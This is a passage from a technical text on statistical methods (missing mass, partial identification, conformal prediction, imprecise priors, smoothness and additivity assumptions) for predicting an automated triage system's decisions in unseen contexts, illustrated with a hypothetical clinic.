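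Even a system that explores may leave very few examples of each alternative. If it took each alternative 1% of the time, 280 visits would include about three trials of a given alternative, with a 6% chance of none. Positivity would hold, but the estimates would be poor. The missing quantities are effects in the environment, so an evaluator could also look for them in other data, such as the records of doctors who treated similar patients at the same clinic.

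### How often a new context will appear

The *missing mass* is the total probability of the contexts that have not appeared in the sample. If cases are independent draws from one distribution, the missing mass is the chance that the next case will have a new context.

Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German naval codes during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that part of the key for the Enigma machine was a three-letter sequence that its operators picked from a book. They tended to reuse some entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to estimate from the sequences already seen how likely the next one was to be a repeat. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

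The *Good–Turing estimate* can be derived by leaving out one observation at a time. Take a record of n patients, set one aside and check whether that patient's context appears among the other n − 1. It is absent exactly when the context appears once in the full record. Do this for every patient in turn. The share of patients whose context was new is

N₁/n,

where N₁ is the number of contexts that appear exactly once, known as *singletons*.

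Because the draws are independent and come from one distribution, any patient could just as well have been the last to arrive. Each check is therefore a fair trial of whether the next patient after n − 1 others brings something new. In symbols, a context with probability p appears exactly once in n cases with probability n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all contexts and dividing by n gives

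Σ p(1 − p)^(n − 1),

which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases. The expected missing mass after all n cases is slightly lower, by at most 1/n.

Suppose the clinic's system reads ten symptoms and 80 of the 4,096 possible contexts appear exactly once among 1,000 patients. The estimated missing mass is 80/1,000, or 8%, so about one in twelve of the next patients should have a combination the clinic has not seen. If all 4,096 contexts were equally common, about 784 would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 78%. The 8% estimate implies that most of the empty contexts are very rare, even though they make up at least three quarters of the list.

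*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that the missing mass falls by 2N₂/n² with each additional case, where N₂ is the number of contexts that appear exactly twice. If the clinic has 30 such contexts, the next 100 patients should lower the missing mass by about 0.6 percentage points.

### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit on the missing mass that is *distribution-free*, meaning that it is valid for every distribution that could have produced the data, given independent draws from it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

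missing mass ≤ N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the added term is 29 percentage points, so the clinic could claim only that the missing mass is at most 37%. With 100,000 patients, it would be 2.9 points. There is also a proven limit on errors in both directions, but with 1,000 cases it exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

The estimate is usually much more accurate than this limit suggests. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n under the least favourable distribution. For 1,000 cases, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points at worst. Chebyshev's inequality converts this mean squared error into a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, whatever the shape of the distribution.

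An error of a few percentage points may be acceptable when the estimate is 8%. Error is more serious when the record has only one singleton and the estimate is 0.1%, because the true value could easily be several times larger. That difference matters if every new context carries some risk of a serious mistake. The natural aim would then be a small *relative error*, with the estimate within, say, 10% of the true value however small that value is.

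Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can guarantee a small relative error in estimating the missing mass, the total probability of unobserved contexts, for every distribution, even with ever more data. Their construction starts with contexts that have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From some point on, they split each context into two, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters. Suppose a record includes every context before a certain pair, only one member of that pair, and nothing after it. If the observed member is the less probable one, the missing mass is 7/5 of what it would be if it were the more probable one. Both cases can produce the same record, so any method gives the same estimate for both and must be substantially wrong in at least one. A longer record will include both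 members of this pair, but the same problem arises at a later one.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that estimates are usually bad. The constants in the proof guarantee failure in only about one in 10,000 records, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they didn't try to improve this figure. The estimate's accuracy depends on the *tail* of the distribution, which describes how probability is shared among rare contexts. When each context is half as probable as the one before, a record has only one or two singletons on average, however long it is, so chance always has a large effect on the count. When the probabilities fall off slowly, as word frequencies do, the number of singletons keeps growing as the record gets longer, and the Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms. Claiming that accuracy requires a reason to believe that the probabilities fall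 off slowly.

The estimate's absolute error can be small with either kind of tail. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* tested the estimate on two artificial distributions over 100 outcomes, one with equal probabilities and one in which each outcome was 5% less probable than the one before. The estimate closely followed the true missing mass in both.

Dependence between cases can distort the estimate more. *Just Wing It* (2024) considers "sticky" sequences, which tend to stay on one item for a while before moving to another. Items then rarely appear just once, so the estimate can remain far too low however long the sequence is. The clinic would have this problem if its patients came in minibuses of ten and everyone on a bus had the same symptoms. No combination would appear just once, so the estimate would be 0% even if every bus had brought a new one. Counting buses instead of patients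 would fix this, since each new combination would then appear once.

### Counting new contexts further ahead

The missing mass describes the next case. An evaluator may also want to know how many new contexts a much longer period of use will bring. Ecologists faced this question in the 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later found a simple formula for a future sample t times as large as the first:

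N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

With t = 1, Corbet's counts give 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. For the clinic, 80 contexts that appeared once and 30 that appeared twice give about 7.7 new contexts among the next 100 patients.

The formula breaks down when t is greater than 1, because the powers of t grow so quickly. For a second expedition twice as long as the first, the last term in Corbet's table alone would add almost 200,000 species. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) stabilized the formula by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. Their version gives reliable forecasts for future samples up to roughly log n times as large as the first. They also proved that no method that works for every distribution can extend this range by more than a constant factor.

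The range of a reliable forecast, as a multiple of the record's length, grows with the logarithm of that length. Increasing the record from 1,000 cases to a million therefore only about doubles the multiple. A company that tests a system on 10,000 requests and then receives billions is far beyond this range. It can still estimate how often new contexts will appear at first, but to forecast reliably how many will eventually appear, it would need an assumption about the tail of rare contexts.

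### Unseen word sequences

Engineers who built speech recognisers in the 1980s constantly had to deal with unseen combinations. Their language models predicted each word from the one or two before it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs and eight trillion possible triples, so most sequences never appear in the training text. If a model gave these unseen sequences a probability of zero, the recogniser would reject any sentence that contained one, however clear the speech.

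Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data*, described a solution that IBM used in its speech recognisers. It relies on a more general form of the Good–Turing estimate, which also corrects the probabilities of items that have appeared only a few times. In the clinic's example, the 80 singletons account for 8% of the record. The corrected estimate of their total probability is lower, at 2N₂/(n − 1), or about 6%, because some appeared only by luck. Lowering the estimates for rare sequences leaves some probability for sequences that never appeared.

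The model must then divide that probability among the unseen sequences. Katz's method *backs off* to a shorter context. If the training text contains "purple" but never "purple kettle", the model bases its estimate on how common "kettle" is overall. This is often sensible, but if "thereby" is more common than "kettle", the model will assign "purple thereby" a higher probability than "purple kettle". The Good–Turing estimate determines how much probability to set aside, but dividing it requires a further assumption about which sequences resemble each other.

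Witten and Bell used a different rule for how much probability to set aside. If a word has appeared N times and T different words have followed it, they estimate the probability of a new follower as T/(N + T). A word that has appeared 100 times with 40 different followers would have a 29% chance of being followed by something new. This rule counts every follower's first appearance as evidence that more new ones will appear, whereas the Good–Turing estimate counts only the followers seen exactly once so far. Statisticians call such adjustments *smoothing*.

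### Learning by imitation

In *imitation learning*, a program learns a task from an expert's recorded demonstrations, without being told how well each action works. The simplest approach is to copy the expert in every state (the context for the next action) that appears in the demonstrations. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked how much worse than the expert such a program must be.

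If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one demonstration there is enough to copy the expert perfectly in that state. All of the error comes from states that the demonstrations never reached, so it depends on the missing mass. A state with probability p is absent from N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass. This product is at most 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.718, so with S possible states the expected missing mass is at most S/(eN). For the clinic's 4,096 contexts, this gives no useful limit with 1,000 patients but a limit of 1.5% with 100,000.

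Mistakes can accumulate when a task has many steps. A program that enters an unfamiliar state may take a wrong action, which can lead to more states the expert never visited. In a task of H steps, it has up to H chances to go wrong and may then do badly for up to H steps. Rajaraman and colleagues found that the expected loss compared with the expert is at most about S · H²/N, so a task twice as long needs about four times as many demonstrations. They also constructed tasks in which no learner can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. Letting the program ask the expert what to do as it goes along doesn't improve the worst case, because it can ask only about states it reaches.

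The result for experts who vary their actions is more surprising. The program's estimates of the expert's probabilities are then imperfect even in states it has seen, but copying the observed frequencies adds almost no loss on average, so the loss still comes from unseen states. The errors cancel out when the aim is to match the expert's average performance, but anyone estimating π(d | c) in one particular context still needs enough observations of that context. These are worst-case results for a program that treats each state separately. If similar states call for similar actions, a program can do better by generalising.

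### What the missing mass leaves open

An estimated missing mass of 8% means that about 8% of future patients will have new contexts, but it doesn't predict how the system will handle them. The leave-one-out argument can also be used to estimate their average referral rate, because each of the 80 singletons was new when it appeared. If the system referred 12 of those patients, we would expect it to refer about 15% of patients with new contexts on average. This doesn't give the referral probability for any particular new context, because the average would be the same if the system referred 15% of patients in every new context or all of the patients in some and none in the others.

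Both figures also depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as the record. Suppose 14 of the 80 singletons were among the 20 children and the other 66 were among the 980 adults. The estimated missing mass is 70% for children but 6.7% for adults. If the clinic merged with a children's hospital and half its patients became children, about 38% of its patients would have new contexts, nearly five times the original estimate.

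The clinic could work this out in advance because its record already includes 20 children, although that is a small number to rely on. It would also have to assume that the hospital's children resemble the ones it has seen. If a new disease brought in patients with combinations of symptoms that previously had almost no chance of occurring, reweighting the old record would not predict how often those combinations would appear.

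## What can be said about an unseen context without further assumptions

If a context has never appeared, the record is consistent with every possible way of deciding in it, and no analysis of the record alone can show which is correct. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) illustrates this with two environments that offer the same two actions. A demonstrator always takes the first action, which gives a reward of 1/2 in both environments. The untried action gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, but the demonstrator's record is the same in both, however long it is.

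In the clinic, the familiar action could be sending weekend adults home, after which half recover. The untried action would be prescribing, which might cure all of them or none.

A *learner* is any rule that turns the record into a choice. Because the two records are identical, a learner must take the untried action with the same probability p in both environments. Its *regret* is how much it loses on average compared with the best action. The regret is (1 − p)/2 in the environment where the untried action pays 1, and p/2 in the one where it pays 0. The larger of these is always at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when p = 1/2. A learner that copies the demonstrator has a worst-case regret of 1/2. One trial of the untried action would identify the environment, and the learner could then avoid regret entirely.

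Yu assumes the learner knows the exact probabilities behind the record, so the problem is one of identification. A single trial is enough to tell the two environments apart only because the untried action always gives the same reward in a given environment. If prescriptions cured 60% of patients in one environment and 40% in the other, the clinic would need dozens of trials.

The same argument applies to predicting a system's decisions. Two triage programs could make identical decisions in every recorded context but differ on weekends, which were never recorded, with one referring every child and the other referring none. Any weekend referral rate predicted from the records will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points for one of the programs.

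Yu also shows that filling every cell may not be enough if the record leaves out part of the context. Suppose the demonstrator sees a coin toss that the record omits, and takes action 1 after heads and action 0 after tails. Action 1 is always followed by a payoff of 1 and action 0 by a payoff of 0. Either the action or the coin could determine the payoff. If the coin does, someone who always took action 1 would receive a payoff of 1 only half the time. The clinic could wrongly credit its prescriptions for recoveries if its system read symptoms that the record omits and prescribed only to patients who were about to recover anyway.

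### Manski's worst-case bound

Knowing nothing about weekend children doesn't prevent the clinic from learning something about its patients as a whole. Suppose weekend children will make up 30% of future patients, and the rest will arrive in the same proportions as before. By the law of total probability,

overall referral rate = 0.7 · (rate for everyone else) + 0.3 · π(refer | weekend child).

The system referred 87 of the 1,000 patients on record, or 8.7%. Weekend children are 30% of future patients, and their referral probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If the 8.7% rate is exact for the other patients, the overall rate is between 0.7 × 8.7% = 6.1% and 6.1% + 30% = 36.1%. More data on the other patients would make the 8.7% more precise, but the range would still be at least 30 percentage points wide.

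Manski developed this kind of bound in 1989 for surveys in which some people don't answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* explains that economists call such bounds *worst-case* because they give the widest range that fits the data without assumptions about what is missing. The overall referral rate is *partially identified*, meaning that knowing the observable probabilities exactly would narrow it to a range but not to a single value. For weekend children alone, the data don't narrow the range at all, so it is still 0 to 1.

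Estimation error makes the range slightly wider. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 87 out of 1,000 is 7.0% to 10.6%, so the overall rate could be from about 5% to 37%.

Even a range this wide can be enough to answer some questions. If the clinic's specialists can see 40% of all patients, they have enough capacity whatever the system does with weekend children. If they can see only 20%, the clinic needs to know more. The range is narrower when unseen contexts are rarer. With a missing mass of 8%, they would add only 8 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate.

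### When no context ever repeats

The triage table has four contexts, so the clinic knows which row is empty. If each context included an exact temperature and a page of notes, almost no two patients would share a context. Nearly every future patient would then have an unseen context, and each recorded context would have only one decision.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether a useful confidence interval for the next patient's decision probability can be distribution-free, like the limit on the missing mass. The requirement is otherwise fairly mild, because a 95% interval only has to contain π(refer | c) at least 95% of the time on average over the possible records and the next patient's context. It may fail more often in some contexts if it does better in others. Barber proved that if contexts never repeat, these intervals have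 a minimum average length that doesn't depend on the size of the record.

Suppose there are two triage programs. One refers each patient with a probability of 10%, whatever the context. The other looks up a fixed decision for each possible context in an enormous table, which its programmers filled at random in advance, with "refer" in 10% of the entries. If no context repeats, every patient uses a new entry, so the two programs produce records that look exactly alike.

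With the lookup table, the true referral probability in any given context is 0 or 1. A valid interval must therefore contain the correct one of these at least 95% of the time. The clinic can't tell which program it has, so it has to compute equally wide intervals for the first program, even though its true probability is 10% everywhere. Since 10% of contexts have a true probability of 1 under the lookup table, and the interval may miss in only 5%, the interval must reach all the way to 1 at least half the time. Barber uses similar arguments with values between 0 and 1 to find the minimum average length. If the true probability is t in every context, with t at most 1/2, the minimum for a 95% interval is

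1 − 0.05/(2t) if t is above 0.05, and t/0.1 otherwise.

| True probability in every context | Minimum average length of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 percentage points |
| 5% | 50 points |
| 10% | 75 points |
| 50% | 95 points |

If the clinic could assume that every patient had the same referral probability, 100 referrals among 1,000 patients would give an interval of 8.2% to 12.0%. A distribution-free interval can't be this narrow even when that assumption is true, because the same method must also work when the system is a lookup table. Barber also constructed a method that comes close to the minimum length when good estimates of the decision probabilities are available, so that minimum can't be raised by much.

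The minimum is small for decisions that are almost certain, although at a rate of 1%, 10 points is still ten times the rate. The minimum is zero for a system that always makes the same decision in a given context. The clinic could then hope for narrow intervals, but only if it could predict that decision.

### Learning from repeated contexts

Real records often fall between the four-row table and a record whose contexts never repeat. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that the number of contexts matters less than whether the record contains enough repeats. They measure variety by the *effective support size* M, the smallest number of contexts that account for most of the probability. M can be far smaller than the number of possible contexts.

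Their main result is that the average length of a distribution-free interval can shrink towards zero only if M is small compared with n², where n is the number of cases. The best possible length is then of the order of

M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

Suppose there are a million equally likely contexts. A record of n cases contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a context.

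| Cases on record | Expected pairs with the same context | Contexts not yet seen | M^(1/4) / n^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 99.0% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 90.5% | 0.10 |

With 1,000 cases, there is a 61% chance that no context repeats, which would leave the clinic in the situation that Barber studied. With 10,000 cases, the clinic can expect about 50 pairs of patients with the same context, although 99% of contexts are still missing from the record. Those pairs make it possible to distinguish the two programs. The lookup table always gives both patients in a pair the same decision, while the random program gives them different decisions 18% of the time. The chance that the random program would treat both patients alike in all 50 pairs is therefore about one in 20,000.

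Lee and Barber's method starts with a guess at the decision probability in each context, perhaps from a statistical model fitted to other data. It then uses the repeated contexts to measure how wrong the guesses are. Each decision is coded as 1 for a referral and 0 for anything else, and its error is that number minus the guess. A single error is weak evidence about the guess, because an unlikely referral can still happen by chance. But if two independent patients have the same context, the product of their errors is, on average, exactly the square of the difference between the guess and the true probability, because the randomness in the two decisions cancels out.

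The average product over K pairs has a random error that shrinks like 1/√K. The product measures a squared difference, so the smallest typical difference we can detect shrinks only like 1/K^(1/4). There are about n²/(2M) pairs, which gives a length proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

The guarantee for these intervals applies to contexts on average, so we can infer little from it about any particular one. The average squared difference would be 0.0081 whether the guesses were wrong by 90 percentage points in 1% of contexts and perfect everywhere else, or wrong by 9 points in every context. The repeated pairs can suggest that the guesses are good overall, but they provide no direct evidence about a context that isn't among them. A 95% guarantee can also hold even if all the failures fall on the same contexts every time.

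The interval is valid whatever the starting guesses are, but poor guesses make it wide. Knowing exactly how common each context is wouldn't reduce the best possible length, because the uncertainty is about what the system decides in a given context.

The table's last column shows how interval length changes with n, not how long an actual interval would be. With a million equally likely contexts and 10,000 cases, Lee and Barber's interval would run from 0% to 100% because its formula contains large constants. They leave a practical version to future work.

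An evaluator who can run the system has the easier option of giving it the same input twice. Drawing 5,000 contexts and testing each twice would produce 5,000 pairs from 10,000 runs, a hundred times as many as the clinic could expect from a record of that size. The guarantee would still be an average over contexts, but the evaluator could also choose one important context and run the system in it as often as necessary.

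### Predicting decisions with conformal prediction

Another approach is to predict the decision itself instead of its probability. *Conformal prediction* produces a *prediction set*, a list of decisions that will include the actual one in at least, say, 95% of cases. This works without assumptions about the distribution, even if the next patient's context is new. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called *split conformal prediction*. Their version is for numerical outcomes, but it needs only small changes for decisions. The clinic could use it as follows:

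1. Divide the 1,000 patients at random into 501 for fitting a model and 499 for checking it.
2. Fit any model that assigns a probability to each decision in each context.
3. For each of the 499 patients, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the decision the system made. Surprising decisions have high scores.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the 475th, since 475 is 95% of 500. Suppose it is 0.90.
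5. For a new patient, list every decision with a score of at most 0.90, which means every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 10%.

If the model gives a new patient an 82% chance of going home, a 14% chance of a referral and a 4% chance of a prescription, the prediction set is "send home or refer".

The proof relies on symmetry. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the other 499, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 500 scores. It therefore has a 475/500 = 95% chance of being among the lowest 475, and ties can only raise this chance. A poor model will produce longer lists, but they will still include the actual decision at least 95% of the time.

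The guarantee covers the list, not the probabilities that the model assigns to the decisions on it. If the system refers 10% of patients at random, listing only "not referred" is correct 90% of the time. That is below 95%, so a valid method must sometimes list both decisions, and the clinic learns nothing from such a list.

This guarantee, like the one for Lee and Barber's intervals, holds on average. Statisticians call this *marginal coverage*, while *conditional coverage* means the guarantee holds in each context separately. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Weekday children make up 2% of the clinic's patients, so the prediction sets could fail for all of them and for 3% of adults and still meet the 95% target.

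The symmetry argument also fails if the new patients come from a different distribution. If weekend children were absent from the record but made up 30% of future patients, the sets might be wrong for all of them, and coverage could fall to 70% × 95% = 66.5%.

Without further assumptions, no better method can give a 95% guarantee in every context. Suppose a context c is almost certain not to appear in the record. If we change any triage system so that it always refers patients in context c, the record will almost certainly be the same as before, so the clinic will compute the same prediction set for c. To be valid for the changed system, the set must include "refer" at least 95% of the time. The same argument applies if we change the system so that it always sends these patients home, or always gives them a prescription. The set must therefore include each of the three decisions at least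 95% of the time, so it will contain at least 2.85 of them on average.

If the outcome is a number, such as a dose, we could move its value in context c as far as we liked. Barber and colleagues cite a theorem, proved by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that any interval with conditional coverage must then have infinite average length in almost every context that has no chance of repeating.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage within every group that contains at least 10% of patients. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the failures fell within one such group, they would affect at most 0.5%/10% = 5% of it. This usually makes the prediction sets much larger, but they proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better, because the group could be any collection of patients that large.

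The clinic can do better if it chooses the groups in advance and has data on each of them. For example, it could run the last three steps separately for children. This would take at least 19 children who weren't used to fit the model. With fewer, no score is high enough to guarantee 95%, so the method has to list every decision. *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) develops a related approach for predicting missing outcomes, such as how patients who went home would have done with a prescription. When contexts repeat, this approach can guarantee coverage given the contexts in the data. When they don't, it groups patients by the probability that their outcome was observed and guarantees coverage for the groups. The approach requires every patient to have had some chance of receiving a prescription,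 so it can't help with weekend adults if the supplier has switched that option off.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Statisticians have long complained that bounds like Manski's are too wide. In 1954, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers. Manski recounts that Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

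The objection is stronger when we compare two treatments. Each patient receives only one, so half of the outcomes are always missing. If the outcome is recovery, the difference between the two recovery rates could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points before we collect any data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the data only halve this range, to a width of 100 points. Without assumptions, the remaining range always includes zero, since every patient might have had the same outcome with the other treatment, so the worst-case bounds alone cannot show that a treatment works.

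Real triage software, unlike a lookup table filled at random, probably treats similar patients alike. Someone who knows that it does can use much narrower intervals, for instance by assuming *smoothness*, which means that small changes in the context produce only small changes in the decision probability. But extreme possibilities are sometimes realistic. For example, a supplier could easily have written a rule to refer every child who arrives at a weekend, when the clinic may have no paediatrician on site.

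Manski's reply to the general complaint is that the width of the range shows how much of a precise answer comes from the assumptions. He also argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, so researchers should begin with weak ones and show what each additional assumption contributes. For the clinic's overall referral rate, with 30% weekend children, this would look as follows:

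| Assumption about weekend children's referral rate | Overall referral rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1% to 36.1% |
| Between 5% and 50% | 7.6% to 21.1% |
| Between 5% (weekend adults) and 15% (weekday children) | 7.6% to 10.6% |
| The same as for everyone else | 8.7% |

The last row resembles the common assumption that data are *missing at random*, meaning that the missing cases don't differ systematically from the observed ones. Manski considers this rarely credible unless researchers have made it true by assigning people at random in an experiment. If the clinic turns children away at weekends, they are missing from the data because of their age and the day they came, and both could affect the system's decision.

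Manski objects to choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as some scientists would, because he considers simplicity vague and knows of no serious reason to believe simpler explanations are more likely to be true. For weekend children, using the 15% rate of weekday children is no simpler than using the 5% rate of weekend adults.

Cochran was right that the widest range is often useless for making a decision. The clinic would have good reason to use the third row if its supplier confirmed that the software treats age and day separately and in a regular way. Without such information, the worst-case range is still correct, and its width is a good reason to run some test cases.

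### Filling the gap with a prior

With a prior over what the system might do, the clinic can calculate a single probability for an unseen context and use it to make decisions. A Bayesian could defend this by arguing that nobody is completely ignorant. The approach is coherent, but the data can't correct the prior for a context that was never observed.

In Yu's two environments, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the untried action gives a reward of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much more probable the record is in one environment than in the other. The record is equally probable in both, so the belief stays at 60% however much data arrives. That person should take the untried action, since its expected reward is 0.6 and the known action's is 0.5, but this choice is only as well justified as the 60% estimate. Testing the untried action first would be more valuable,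 because a learner that knew the environment could choose the better action in each and expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 from every later choice.

A uniform prior does not avoid the need for such reasons, because its estimate depends on how the options are divided, even when nothing about the patients changes. For weekend children, Laplace's rule of succession gives a referral probability of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 50% if we treat the decision as a choice between referring and not referring. If we instead give equal weight to the system's three options, the probability is 33%. If the supplier replaced "refer" with "urgent referral" and "routine referral", there would be four options, and the total probability of a referral would go back up to 50%.

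The statistician Peter Walley concluded that a single prior can't represent ignorance. According to *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), he proved that only one coherent model satisfies two reasonable principles for a state of ignorance, and that it gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. But someone who started with every possible prior would never learn anything, because however much data they saw, there would be some prior that the data barely changed.

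Walley's practical compromise, which he published in 1996, is the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. A Dirichlet prior works like a number of imaginary cases, s, divided among the possible decisions. The uniform prior has one imaginary case for each decision, so a system with 100 options would start with 100 of them. As *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) explains, Walley fixes s in advance, somewhere between 1 and 2, and considers every way of dividing it among the options. If the system took decision d in k of n cases, the probability that it will do so next time ranges from

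k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

The lower limit comes from priors that assign almost none of the imaginary cases to d, and the upper limit comes from priors that assign almost all of them to d.

| Count | Uniform prior, two options | Walley's range, s = 1 | Walley's range, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 700 | 10.1% | 10.0% to 10.1% | 10.0% to 10.3% |
| 3 of 20 | 18.2% | 14.3% to 19.0% | 13.6% to 22.7% |
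| 0 of 280 | 0.35% | 0% to 0.36% | 0% to 0.71% |
| 0 of 0 | 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Unlike the uniform prior, Walley's model makes the difference between the two kinds of empty cell easy to see. It gives a narrow range for the probability that a weekend adult receives a prescription, because none of the 280 observed did, and the full range from 0 to 1 for weekend children, because none were observed. Splitting "refer" into two options would not change the range for referrals as a whole.

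These ranges show how much the prediction for the next patient depends on the prior. They are not confidence intervals and don't include all the uncertainty about the true rate. For 3 out of 20, the Clopper–Pearson interval of 3.2% to 37.9% is much wider than either of Walley's ranges.

The choice of s is also somewhat arbitrary. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) notes that s determines how quickly the lower and upper probabilities converge as data accumulate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which studies equipment failures, argues that with s = 2 the model draws conclusions too quickly from zero counts. The same concern might apply to the clinic. If the system prescribed to 1% of weekend adults, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no prescriptions among 280, yet 1% is above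 Walley's upper limit of 0.71%. A larger s would raise this limit, but the range for weekend children is 0% to 100% for every value of s.

The model gives this answer because it treats each context separately. A Bayesian could choose a prior that connects the contexts, so that decisions about weekday children and weekend adults also affect the prediction for weekend children. The prediction would then depend on how similar the prior assumes these groups are, and a record without weekend children can't be used to check that assumption.

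## Assumptions about how contexts resemble one another

To predict the referral rate for weekend children, the clinic has to assume that they resemble patients it has already seen. Several reasonable versions of this assumption give different predictions. To compare them, we first treat the three observed rates as exact: 10% for weekday adults, 5% for weekend adults and 15% for weekday children.

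### Smoothness

Smoothness, the assumption that similar contexts have similar decision probabilities, gives a prediction only if the clinic specifies how much those probabilities can differ. Suppose that changing only the age group or only the day moves the referral probability by at most 10 percentage points. Weekend children differ from weekday children only in the day, so their rate must be between 5% and 25%. They differ from weekend adults only in age group, so their rate must also be at most 15%, which leaves a range of 5% to 15%. Weekday adults differ from weekend children in both attributes, so their rate could be up to 20 points away and doesn't narrow the range further.

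The record rules out any limit below 5 points, because weekday adults differ by 5 points from both weekend adults and weekday children. A limit of 5 points would put the rate for weekend children at exactly 10%, and a limit of 15 points would allow anything from 0% to 20%.

Data from the three observed contexts cannot show that the limit also holds for children on weekends, since the supplier may have written a separate rule for them.

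### Additivity

*Additivity* is the assumption that an attribute has the same effect whatever the other attributes are. For the clinic, it means that

π(refer | c) = a + b · (1 for a child, 0 for an adult) + g · (1 at a weekend, 0 on a weekday).

The rate for weekday adults gives a = 10%. Being a child adds 5 points and coming on a weekend subtracts 5, so the prediction for weekend children is 10%.

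Effects might instead add on another scale. Many statistical models, including logistic regression, assume that effects add in the logarithm of the odds, where the *odds* of a referral are p/(1 − p). Each effect then multiplies the odds. Among adults, the odds fall from 0.111 on weekdays to 0.053 at weekends, so a weekend multiplies them by about 0.47. If it does the same for children, their odds fall from 0.176 on weekdays to 0.084 at weekends, a probability of about 7.7%.

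The choice of scale matters here because the rates are low. If the three rates had been 50%, 45% and 55%, both versions would predict 50%.

Both versions have three unknown numbers, so they can fit almost any three rates perfectly. The clinic could refute additivity in probability only if it led to an impossible prediction. For example, if the system referred 2% of weekday children, the prediction for weekend children would be −3%. Additivity in log-odds can't be refuted even this way, because it never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. The clinic could test additivity better if it also knew the time of each visit, because it could then check whether afternoons change the rate by the same amount for adults and children. If the amounts differed, additivity would be less plausible for weekends too, but finding the same amount wouldn't prove that it holds there.

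### Partial pooling

A *hierarchical model* treats the decision probabilities in different contexts as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. This assumes that the contexts are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the decisions we have no reason to expect a higher rate in one context than in another. The model pulls the estimate for each context towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few observations. Statisticians call this *partial pooling* because it is a compromise between analysing each context separately and pooling them all.

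The clinic's three observed rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Using a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is like adding 35 imaginary patients to the data, 3.5 of whom the system referred.

| Context | Observed rate | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday adults | 70/700 = 10.0% | 73.5/735 = 10.0% |
| Weekend adults | 14/280 = 5.0% | 17.5/315 = 5.6% |
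| Weekday children | 3/20 = 15.0% | 6.5/55 = 11.8% |
| Weekend children | none | 3.5/35 = 10.0% |

The estimate for weekend children comes entirely from the common distribution, which puts 95% of its probability between about 2.5% and 22%. Even this range is too narrow, because three contexts are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The differences between the observed rates also include sampling error, which is about 8 points for weekday children. A full Bayesian analysis would treat the mean and the spread as unknown, and its result would depend heavily on their priors.

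With more contexts, the clinic could test the model by leaving out one context at a time and predicting its rate from the others. The predictions would fail if, for instance, the rates fell into two separate clusters. But the test can include only contexts in the record. If the clinic turns children away at weekends because they tend to need urgent care elsewhere, the missing context is not a random draw from the same distribution as the others.

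This simple model also ignores that weekend children share an attribute with two of the other groups. A better model might start from the additive prediction and let each context deviate from it. The clinic would then need to know how large such deviations usually are, but it cannot learn this from its small table, because the additive formula fits the three observed rates exactly.

### Causal invariance

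*Causal invariance* is the assumption that a decision depends on its direct causes in the same way in every setting:

π(d | causes, setting) = π(d | causes).

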